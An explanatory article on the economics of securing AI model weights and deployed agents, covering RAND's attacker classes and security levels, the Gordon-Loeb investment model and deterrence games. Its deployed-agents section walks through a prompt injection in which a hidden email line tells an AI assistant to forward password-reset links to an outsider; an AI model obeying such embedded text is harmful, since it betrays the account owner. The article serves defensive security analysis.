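# The economics of defending AI model weights and deployed agents against attackers

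## What is being defended, and from whom

The economics of AI security concerns what attackers stand to gain from AI systems, what an attack costs them, and how much a defender should spend to stop them. It is part of the economics of information security, which treats a break-in as an attacker's decision as well as a technical failure. An attacker weighs the gain against the cost, and a defender can try to reduce the gain or raise the cost.

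AI companies and their customers need to protect both the model's weights, which are a huge file of numbers, and the agents that use the model to read mail, run code or spend money for someone. An attacker who fools an agent can cause one or more bad actions before someone notices, but the defender can then repair the flaw and keep using the agent. Fast repair therefore greatly limits the damage from these attacks. It does almost nothing after a theft of weights, because the thief keeps the copy for good, so protecting weights depends almost entirely on stopping the thief from completing the copy.

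### Model weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model gives useful answers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing the model's knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Nearly all the expense is in producing the file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the GPT-4 training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. These are old figures for old models, but they show why someone might prefer stealing a model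 to training one.

Copying costs almost nothing by comparison. A computer copies a file perfectly and leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the owner. The thief's main costs are in reaching the file and then in exfiltration, which means moving data out of the defender's systems without permission. The weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) run to terabytes, and RAND argues that this size makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot or block.

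A developer can't switch off or update a stolen copy of the weights, because the copy runs on the thief's own hardware and depends on nothing the developer controls. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, described the consequences in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). The developer can't monitor how the thief uses the model, because the thief no longer goes through the developer's service, and the thief can remove the safeguards with further training. The thief still needs computing power, some knowledge of the model's architecture and some skill in machine learning, but Nevo called such requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

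Some developers publish their weights, and the same consequences follow. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". RAND leaves published models out of its study because there is no point in guarding one copy when anyone can download another.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a partial substitute for stealing weights because it copies some of the other model's ability. OpenAI and Anthropic say that Chinese companies have done this to them many times, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Unlike a thief who has the weights, someone distilling a model has to keep sending it questions, which gives the developer a chance to notice and close the account.

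### Deployed agents

A deployed agent is a model that reads outside content and acts on someone's behalf through tools, accounts or code. For example, an assistant might be able to read a person's inbox, send messages and pay bills. When its owner types "deal with this morning's mail", the software around the model fetches the new messages and puts them in the model's input along with the owner's request. The model then outputs a next step, such as a request to send a reply, and the software carries it out with the owner's credentials.

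Now suppose a stranger sends an email that looks like an invoice. It contains a line near the bottom, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to search the inbox for password-reset links and forward them to an outside address. The model receives this line in the same stream of text as the owner's request. Developers train models to tell the two apart, and this often works, but nothing in the model strictly separates commands from text it is only meant to read. If the model follows the hidden line, the software forwards the links, and the mail server handles the message like any other from the owner's account. The attacker needs only the victim's email address and doesn't have to break into a computer.

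A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads, meant to make the agent act for the attacker. It differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, which changes who has a reason to pay for the defence. The owner of an email assistant wants protection from injected instructions, while a user attempting a jailbreak would prefer no protection.

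Agents also run on ordinary software, which has security flaws of its own. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) describes an attacker who used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, rather than prompt injection, to execute code on one of NEAR AI's servers. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and accessed 18 agents on an older system, including their chat histories, settings and logs. NEAR AI then patched the flaw on all the servers that run its models, revoked active sessions and replaced the agents' access tokens.

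Those repairs shut the attacker out, but they couldn't make the chat histories private again. So an attack on an agent can cause a loss as permanent as a weight theft, although usually a much smaller one. A flaw in the serving software may also endanger both the weights and the agents, because a server has to load a model's weights to run it.

For defenders, the worst software flaw is a zero-day, which attackers start using before a fix exists, so even a diligent security team has nothing to install. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described zero-days as incredibly common and called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" even compared with other software. He blamed the rush to market and extensive dependencies on other people's code.

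### The two assets compared

| | Model weights | Deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Property at stake | Secrecy of a file | Correct behaviour, plus the secrecy of whatever the agent can read |
| Number of attempts | Few serious ones; a single success is enough | Many, cheap and easy to repeat |
| Typical attacker | Insiders, organised criminals, state agencies | Anyone who can put text in front of the agent, from amateurs upwards |
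| Reversibility of loss | None once a copy is out | Partial: the owner can revoke access and perhaps recover a payment, but leaked data stays leaked |
| Who can repair | Nobody, after the copy; before it, the developer and whoever hosts the weights | The model's developer, the company that built the agent, and the customer who sets its permissions |

A simple way to put both columns on one scale is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the loss it causes. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of having its weights stolen this year, and the theft would cost it $200 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million.

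An agent business can arrive at the same figure by a very different route. Imagine that attackers send its agents 20 million malicious messages a year, that one in a thousand works, and that each success costs $100. That again comes to $2 million. But if the company closes the flaw at the end of January, and the attacks would have come evenly through the year, it loses only about $167,000. The developer who closes the hole in its network the day after the weights have gone saves nothing on that model. (All these numbers are invented.)

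Losses from stolen weights would also be rare but large, which the average doesn't show. In 99 years out of 100 the developer would lose nothing and might well conclude that it was overspending on security. Nobody knows that the chance of theft is 1 per cent, and it depends heavily on who is trying to steal the weights.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND addressed that problem with two matching scales. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) according to the resources behind them. Each class has a corresponding security level (SL1 to SL5), defined by the strongest class of attacker a system can probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research know-how, keeps the same five classes.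 The staff, time and money figures below are rough upper bounds for one operation.

| Attacker class | Staff | Time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most of their efforts |
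| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources and far better access | Several months | $1 million | SL3 can likely stop them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

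The budget figures are for attackers. RAND gives no comparable cost estimates for the security levels, though it says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

Comparing budgets also understates the gap between a criminal gang and a state. An OC4 operation can use legal cover and intercepted communications, which a gang can't buy at any sensible price. States also reuse their tools, so one more attack may cost them far less than its full price suggests. RAND thinks the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A defence that would probably survive one attempt may be much less likely to survive ten by the same state.

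RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because it judged that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. Nevo illustrated the insider risk to Rodriguez and Harris with a calculation. Suppose 50 employees have full access to the weights, and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure that any given one of them would never steal them. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of a leak. With ten employees, the chance of a leak falls to about 18 per cent.

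The 2 per cent is a guess, and doubts about a colleague don't measure the rate of theft. Still, the calculation shows why the number of people with access matters so much. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's position in 2024 was that SL5 was not yet possible, and it worded its definition of SL5 cautiously to match. It says that the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

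That word "likely" makes it hard to calculate an expected loss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the point in its assessment of one AI company's safety policy, which promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". RAND defines the OC2 attacker by a budget and a number of weeks but doesn't say whether "likely" means 60 per cent or 95, so a company can reach SL2 without anyone knowing what probability to put into the formula. An OC2 attacker would succeed in two attempts out of five at 60 per cent and one in twenty at 95 per cent, which is an eightfold difference in expected loss at the same security level.

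The scales also cover little of agent security. RAND built them for weight theft and left out prompt injection unless it leads to code execution. A company could protect its weights with SL4 defences and still sell an email assistant that an amateur can fool with one message.

### What attackers have actually taken

By 2024, RAND had counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. Both leaked through people who already had legitimate access to the file, so the cases are evidence about how hard it is to control copies, but we can learn little from them about how well a developer's network withstands a break-in.

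Two breaches at Fireworks AI in autumn 2026 were closer to ordinary theft. The company runs models for more than 10,000 customers, and Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported its latest warning to them in November. According to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October, and investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group seeking money. Attackers then compromised an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines on 24 October.

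Accounts differ on what was taken. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia, citing the company's statement of 9 November, lists model weights among the compromised information. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, says the earlier breach had already exposed partially built models in some cases.

If Inc. Russia's summary is accurate, it is no longer safe to claim that no outsider has ever accessed a company's model weights. However, none of these accounts identifies whose weights they were or mentions a leading developer's closed model. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, so the most likely loss is customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. That would hurt those customers but would not give criminals a new frontier model. Fireworks has been revoking the compromised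 credentials, but it cannot revoke any weights the attackers copied.

The public reports thus show that leaks have happened and that criminals have probably reached some weights, but they include no confirmed theft of a leading closed model. Alper also writes that few cases of stolen weights are known. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid a backdoor in a company's software updates that gave them a way into 18,000 organisations. Nevo writes that they had about 14 months of undetected access.

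Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, has tried to get a better count. He wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach their weights. Even complete answers would cover only the attempts the companies noticed.

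## How much to spend when the threat is fixed

A developer's security budget should depend on how quickly the chance of a breach falls as spending rises, not only on the expected loss. If the expected loss is $2 million a year, a $50,000 measure that halves the risk is well worth buying, but spending the full $2 million would be a waste unless it removed the risk entirely.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a simple model of how much to spend on security, and later researchers still use it as a starting point. The model assumes that attackers behave the same way however good the defence is, so the problem becomes an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

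### The model

A firm has one body of information to protect and must decide how many dollars, z, to add to its existing security. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, and the firm can't change either factor.

The last ingredient is the breach function, S(z, v), a formula for how the probability of a successful attack falls as security spending rises. The firm chooses the z that minimises its total cost:

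z + S(z, v) × L

The first term is the security bill and the second is the expected loss that remains after the firm has paid it.

Gordon and Loeb made three assumptions about S, the chance of a breach. First, an asset with no vulnerability stays that way. Second, spending nothing leaves the chance of a breach at v. Third, for a vulnerable asset, each extra dollar lowers that chance, but by less than the dollar before it, and enough money can bring it as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero.

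The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best budget is zero. The best budget is always below vL, the expected loss with no extra security, because that is the most security could save.

### Two breach functions

To find out how far below vL the budget should be, Gordon and Loeb tried two formulas for S. Their class I, which we can call the division formula, is

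S = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys, with α above zero and β at least 1. An extra dollar lowers the expected loss by αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β + 1). Setting that equal to one dollar and solving for z gives the best budget:

z = ((αβvL)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1) / α

When β is 1, this becomes (√(αvL) − 1) / α. The budget is zero for assets with very low vulnerability v, and above a threshold it rises more and more slowly as v increases.

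Their class II, the power formula, is

S = v^(αz + 1)

and the same steps give a best budget of ln(1 / (−αvL ln v)) / (α ln v). This formula has a surprising consequence for very vulnerable assets. If αz is 1, a breach chance of 50 per cent falls to 25 per cent, but a chance of 99 per cent only falls to about 98. So the firm may do best to leave its most vulnerable information alone and protect something else. With L at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, Gordon and Loeb found that spending was worthwhile only for values of v between about 0.1 and 0.7. They gave the example of a firm that is trying to sell one of its divisions. The news can leak from so many employees and business contacts that monitoring them all may cost more than the secret is worth.

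### A worked example

Suppose a developer believes that an attack on its model weights is certain this year, that the attack has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and that a theft would cost the company $1 billion. Suppose also that the division formula applies, with β = 1 and α = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per dollar. With these values, the first $25 million of extra spending halves the chance of theft, and halving it again takes another $50 million. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer.

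Multiplying α, v and L gives 4 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 × $1 billion = 4. The square root of 4 is 2, subtracting 1 leaves 1, and dividing by α gives a budget of $25 million. The chance of theft falls to 0.1 / 2, or 5 per cent.

| Extra spending | Chance of theft | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 7.1% | $71.4 million | $81.4 million |
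| $25 million | 5% | $50 million | $75 million |
| $50 million | 3.3% | $33.3 million | $83.3 million |
| $75 million | 2.5% | $25 million | $100 million |

The first dollar saves about $4, and the last dollar of the $25 million saves about $1. A developer that spends $75 million is no better off on average than one that spends nothing.

Under the best budget, the developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. This also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it doesn't care whether it faces that risk or a certain loss of $50 million, because the average loss is the same. A real company might care a great deal, especially if the larger loss would bankrupt it. Gordon and Loeb say that a firm that dislikes risk should spend more.

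### Where the 37 per cent limit comes from

The developer in the example spends 25 per cent of its original expected loss of $100 million. With β = 1, the best budget is never a larger share than this, and it reaches 25 per cent only when αvL equals 4. If the theft would cost $10 billion, the best budget rises to about $133 million, but that is only 13 per cent of the expected loss of $1 billion.

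The ceiling rises with β. It equals (β / (β + 1))^(β + 1), which is about 30 per cent when β is 2 and approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as β grows. Under the power formula, the budget's share of the expected loss is ln(x) / x, where x is −αvL ln v, and it also peaks at 1/e, when x equals e.

The model's best-known result is that a firm should spend at most about 37 per cent of its expected loss on extra security. If the model is right, a firm that treats this maximum as a target will usually overspend.

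Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to other breach functions. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds for all log-convex functions, meaning those where the percentage of the remaining risk that each extra dollar removes never increases. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that Yuliy Baryshnikov reached the same result independently.

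To prove the bound, let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget, z. The next dollar would save exactly $1, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains, and every earlier dollar must have removed at least that fraction. Compounded over all z dollars, this means the original expected loss vL must have been at least R × e^(z/R). The budget's share of the original loss, z/vL, is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R). Since u × e^(−u) is never more than 1/e for any number u, that share is at most 1/e.

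Lelarge also explained why security might work this way. Suppose an attacker has to get past several independent protections, each of which stops a fixed share of attacks. Two filters that each stop half of malicious messages would together let a quarter through. If the defender buys the best-value protections first, later dollars remove a smaller percentage of the remaining risk than earlier ones, and the limit holds.

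### Where the limit fails

Other breach functions break it. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered a threat that the firm can eliminate by spending a fixed sum b. His formula is

S = v(1 − z/b)^k

for spending below b, and zero after that. The highest share of the expected loss that the best budget can reach is ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1). If k is just above 2, this is almost 50 per cent.

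Gordon and Loeb's assumptions don't allow the breach chance to reach zero. Willemson made his 50 per cent example satisfy all of their assumptions by keeping his curve up to a point beyond the best budget and then giving it a tail that approaches zero without reaching it. He then dropped one technical condition, that the curve's second derivative be continuous, which allows k to come close to 1 and the share to come close to 100 per cent as a result. The curve is then nearly a straight line, and each dollar buys almost the same protection until the threat is gone, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly every other dollar up to b is too.

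Willemson credits Kjell Hausken, who changed the assumptions more radically, with the first counterexamples. Ebel and Mitra describe one of Hausken's cases, in which the returns to security spending rise at first and only later diminish. A firm then gets little protection from a small budget and much more from a larger one. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the Gordon-Loeb model, accepts that the 37 per cent rule doesn't always hold.

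So the 37 per cent figure depends on the shape of the curve, and there is little evidence of its real shape. Willemson's later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured the power formula. But the researchers compared that formula only with the division formula, and Willemson points out that another might fit much better. He also doubts that the power formula can be right as it stands, because it implies that no amount of spending can make an asset safer if its vulnerability is 100 per cent.

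### Protection that comes in steps

Rising returns are a serious possibility for model weights when the attacker is a capable state. Lelarge's argument works for layers, where the attacker has to beat every protection. A state can also choose between separate routes to the same file and needs only one of them, so the developer has to deal with every route the state can use. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists routes including physical access to sensitive systems, compromised suppliers, bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. The RAND study of model weights identified 38 meaningfully distinct attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

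Suppose the state has ten possible routes, tries every open one, and has an independent 50 per cent chance of success on each. With all ten open, it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Closing five routes lowers that by only three percentage points, to 96.9 per cent, whereas closing the last remaining route lowers it by fifty, from 50 per cent to zero.

Suppose, in the same example, that there is a one in ten chance that the state attacks this year, a theft would cost $1 billion, and each route costs $8 million to close. Doing nothing leaves an expected loss of $99.9 million. Closing five routes costs $40 million and leaves an expected loss of $96.9 million, for a total of $136.9 million, which is much worse than doing nothing. Closing all ten costs $80 million and leaves no loss, so it is the best choice, even though it costs about 80 per cent of the expected loss from doing nothing. If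 each route cost $11 million to close, closing all ten would cost $110 million, which is more than the expected loss from doing nothing, so the best budget would be zero.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* advises managers to add $1 million at a time for as long as each million saves at least a million. In this case, a manager who followed that advice would spend nothing, because closing the first route costs $8 million and saves about $100,000.

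The example is deliberately extreme. Some measures, such as reducing the number of people who can access the weights, protect several routes at once. Closing the easy routes also stops criminals who couldn't use the difficult ones, so the first half of the budget may buy a lot of protection against a gang but very little against a state.

Even so, much of what a developer needs against the strongest states has to be built in large pieces. A developer can add another monitoring tool next month, but a half-built isolated data centre is of little use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority state operations. Its online edition has 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staffing that developers must plan years ahead if they want this level of security by 2028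 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar divide in protecting research know-how, where the lower levels mostly extend ordinary company controls and the higher ones need increasingly isolated systems and facilities.

Gordon and Loeb recognised that security often comes in discrete pieces, but argued that firms can usually divide the actual spending into small amounts, so a smooth curve is a reasonable first approximation. They also acknowledged that their limit depends on there being no new fixed costs. Suppose the developer in the $25 million example must first pay $20 million for a secure building that does nothing by itself. The best total budget becomes $45 million, or 45 per cent of the expected loss. If the building costs $30 million, the developer does better to spend nothing.

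Nobody has published a measured breach function for a state attack on model weights, so the idea that breach risk falls in steps as spending rises is an inference from the number of attack routes and the kind of equipment involved. If this is right, a developer that can afford only half of an SL5 programme shouldn't expect half the protection against an OC5 attacker.

### Which asset fits the model better

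The Gordon-Loeb model covers assets like AI model weights. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, interprets its "information sets" broadly enough to include algorithms and intellectual property. However, it is hard to find the numbers to put into the model.

Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for estimating v, and for weights a developer can learn very little from its own record. It would need about 300 years without a theft to be 95 per cent confident that the annual chance of theft is no higher than 1 per cent, and it would have to be sure that it had noticed every theft. The budget depends heavily on v. In the $25 million example, a vulnerability of 2.5 per cent would justify no extra spending, while 40 per cent would justify $75 million.

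The loss is no easier to estimate. Gordon and Loeb assume that L is finite and not catastrophic, and they say they didn't intend their model for protecting national assets. A leading developer's weights might well be a national asset. L also includes only the firm's own losses, so it leaves out any harm that a thief does to other people with the stolen model.

Deployed agents are a much better fit. A company can send thousands of malicious messages to its own agent and count how many work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes one prompt-injection method that compromised 31 of 36 real applications, and a benchmark in which a mixture of attacks succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time on average across 13 models. These results come from older models and are a poor guide to today's success rates, but they show that researchers can measure something close to v. Repeating the test after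 installing a filter gives the company a second point on its breach function. It can also estimate the typical loss from its records of refunds, staff hours and customer complaints.

These measurements make the million-at-a-time method practical, and its results can differ from what expected losses alone would suggest. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an invented manufacturing company with two databases, one with an expected loss of $80 million and the other with $20 million. The guide assumes that security works faster on the more vulnerable database, so spending another million there stops being worthwhile after $3 million, compared with $4 million for the other database.

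Risk neutrality is also easier to accept for agents. In the earlier example, the agent business and the developer both had an expected loss of $2 million. If attacks on the agents succeed or fail independently, the agent business's yearly loss will usually be within $30,000 of that average, while the developer's will never be close to it.

Real attacks on agents aren't independent, because one successful message can be sent to thousands of people. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the original framework as static and extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts. The original model also covers only one period, so it can't distinguish a company that fixes a flaw in an hour from one that takes a month, except by giving the faster company a smaller loss, L.

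An agent's measured v also goes out of date. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, point out that blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, and that further training can undo earlier protection. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that prompt-based defences make agents less likely to follow injected instructions, but that attackers can design new injections to get past a fixed guard. A filter that stops 99 per cent of last month's attacks may therefore stop a much smaller share of next month's.

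Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that they hadn't modelled attackers who change strategy in response to new security. Ebel and Mitra added such an attacker to the model and found that the defender should generally spend substantially more than in the original.

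## What changes when attackers respond to the defence

An attacker who can see that a defence is strong may decide that attacking isn't worth the cost. Security spending can then reduce the number of attacks as well as the chance that each one works, and a large enough budget may stop them altogether.

Economists often model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a level of security first and the attacker sees it before deciding how hard to try. Because the defender can predict that response, it picks the budget that will leave it best off once the attacker has responded. This order of moves suits AI security reasonably well, since a company has to build its defences before it knows who will test them.

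### The price of deterrence

Ebel and Mitra adapted their game from a Cold War model of weapons deployment that dates from about 1951. The attacker makes y attempts, each of which costs c and has an independent chance s of working, and gains G if at least one of them works. The attacker's expected profit is

G × (1 − (1 − s)^y) − cy

Each attempt adds less to the attacker's expected gain than the one before it, because an earlier attempt may already have succeeded. So if the first attempt isn't worth making, the attacker makes none. This happens when s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the value of success. This threshold is close to c/G when c is much smaller than G. If an attempt costs $1,000 and success brings $100,000, the defender has to bring s down to about 1 per cent.

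Ebel and Mitra define the price of deterrence as the cost of lowering s to that threshold. In their example, each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of working if the defender adds no security, and that chance falls as the defender spends more, following the division formula from the Gordon-Loeb model. A breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. The table applies their formulas to several budgets and allows fractions of an attempt.

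| Extra spending | Chance that one attempt works | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.28 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.61 |
| 2.15 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.47 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.85 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | 6.88 |

The Gordon-Loeb formula gives an optimal spend of 1.74 here, on the assumption that the attacker won't react. But the attacker nearly doubles the number of attempts, and the defender's total cost is 8.61. The defender would do better to spend 6.88 and face no attacks. This spending is about 74 per cent of the 9.28 it would expect to lose by doing nothing, twice the Gordon-Loeb limit of 37 per cent.

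As the defence improves, attempts rise at first because the attacker must try more often for the same prize. They peak when the attacker is spending 1/e (about 37 per cent) of what a success is worth, and then fall to zero. A company that counted attempts might wrongly conclude that its early spending had made things worse. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, shows that the overall chance of a breach falls throughout.

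Depending on the numbers, the defender's best choice is to spend enough to deter attacks entirely, spend less and accept some attacks, or spend nothing. Small changes in the numbers can change which option is best. Ebel and Mitra give an example that uses the power formula, in which a breach is worth $100,000 to both sides and each attempt costs $10,000. By their formulas, the best budget rises to about $94,000 as the initial vulnerability approaches 80 per cent. Just past that point, the best budget drops to zero, and the firm should expect to lose about $94,000 instead.

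This model suits weight theft well because the attacker collects G once. RAND's rough upper bound for the cost of an OC4 state operation is $10 million. If a state valued a model's weights at $200 million, the developer would have to keep each operation's chance of success below about 5 per cent to deter the state. At a value of $1 billion, the limit would be about 1 per cent. Both valuations are invented, and RAND defines SL4 too loosely for us to know whether an SL4 system would meet either limit.

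The model also assumes that the defender learns nothing from a failed attempt. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that each attempt may alert the defender, who can then block that form of attack. This should discourage attackers from making many attempts, especially against agents, where a company can repair a flaw after seeing it used once. The game would need to represent time in order to include repair.

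### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan provide one. In their game, an AI system has a flaw that neither side has found, and it works as follows.

1. The defender chooses a discovery rate, m, and a repair rate, μ. The discovery rate is how quickly it finds and removes flaws before anyone exploits them, using automated testing and red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf). The repair rate is how quickly it ends a compromise once an attacker has got in.
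2. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a search effort, a, which costs c per unit and has to be paid in advance. The attacker then finds the flaw at rate ra, where r is the productivity of each unit of effort.
3. If the defender finds the flaw first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker gains v, and the defender loses L, for each unit of time until the repair. (This v is a gain per unit of time, not the vulnerability in the Gordon-Loeb model.)

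Both sides find the flaw at random times. The chance that the attacker gets there first, which is the compromise probability, is

ra / (ra + m)

It works like a lottery in which the attacker holds ra tickets and the defender holds m. A compromise lasts 1/μ on average, so winning is worth v/μ to the attacker, whose expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

The attacker should keep adding effort until another unit brings in only what it costs. Setting the extra gain equal to c and solving for a gives the best response:

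a = (√(vrm / (cμ)) − m) / r

If this is negative, the attacker doesn't search at all. That happens when

mμ ≥ vr/c

This is because the attacker's first small amount of effort wins the race with a probability of about r/m per unit. A win is worth v/μ, so that effort has an expected return of vr/(mμ) per unit. The attacker stays away if that return is no more than c.

In their numerical examples, Majumdar and Chavan set v to 4, L to 8 and everything else to 1. The attacker's best effort is then √4 − 1, or 1, and the compromise probability is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent. Compromises last one unit of time on average, so the defender expects to lose 8 × 0.5, or 4. Deterrence requires mμ to reach 4, which the defender can do by doubling both rates to 2.

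Suppose that the defender can double either the rate at which it discovers flaws or the speed at which it repairs them. In this model, either choice cuts the probability of compromise from 50 to 29 per cent. Faster repair has this effect because a flaw that will soon be fixed is worth less to the attacker, who therefore searches less for it. Faster repair also halves the length of each compromise, so the defender's expected loss falls from 4 to about 1.2, compared with about 2.3 for faster discovery.

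### Why a defender might tolerate attacks

The best combination of rates depends on how much it costs to raise each one. The table shows the best combination at five pairs of prices, calculated from the same numbers.

| Price of discovery | Price of repair | What to fund | Compromise probability | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Neither | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
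| 3 | 2 | Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both, but not enough to deter | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Both, enough to deter | 0 | 0 |

The average in the last column includes the cases in which the attacker loses the race.

Extra protection isn't worth buying if discovery costs at least 2 per unit and repair at least 6. Deterrence is best if discovery costs 1 or less, or repair costs 0.25 or less. In all other cases, the defender should buy some protection and let the attacks continue.

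In the fourth row, discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2. Deterring the attacker would cost at least 3.43, with m raised to 2.31 and μ to 1.73. The defender does better to spend 1.40, which raises m to 1.09 and μ to 1.63. It still expects to lose 1.63 to attacks, but preventing that loss would cost another 2.03. Its total cost is therefore 3.03, compared with 3.43 for deterrence and 4 for doing nothing.

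If repair becomes slightly cheaper in that fourth case, the compromise probability doesn't change. The defender buys more repair and less discovery, keeping the product mμ the same, so the agent is compromised just as often but each compromise ends sooner. A company that only counted incidents would see no improvement.

Majumdar and Chavan say that their parameters are illustrative and not calibrated to data on real attacks. Their simulations of the race matched their formulas closely, with a compromise probability of 49.8 per cent in the baseline case, but this checks the algebra and not whether real attackers behave this way. The game follows one flaw at a time, although the paper separately considers repairs that cover whole families of attacks. The paper therefore supports the general case for repairing agents quickly, but a company can't use it to work out how much to spend on doing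 so.

### The same race for model weights

In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the attacker earns money only while the compromise lasts. This fits someone using a hijacked agent to send spam, but not a thief who can keep the stolen weights. The game needs only a small change to cover theft, but Majumdar and Chavan don't make it, so what follows extends their model and is not one of their findings.

Suppose that the thief gains a lump sum, V, on completing the copy. The expected profit becomes

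V × ra / (ra + m) − ca

and the thief stays away only if

m ≥ rV/c

The repair rate no longer appears, so if V is 4 and r and c are both 1, the defender has to raise m to 4, however quickly it could repair the hole afterwards. The table compares the chance of a compromised agent (v = 4) with the chance of stolen weights (V = 4).

| Discovery rate (m) | Repair rate (μ) | Agent compromised | Weights stolen |
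|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
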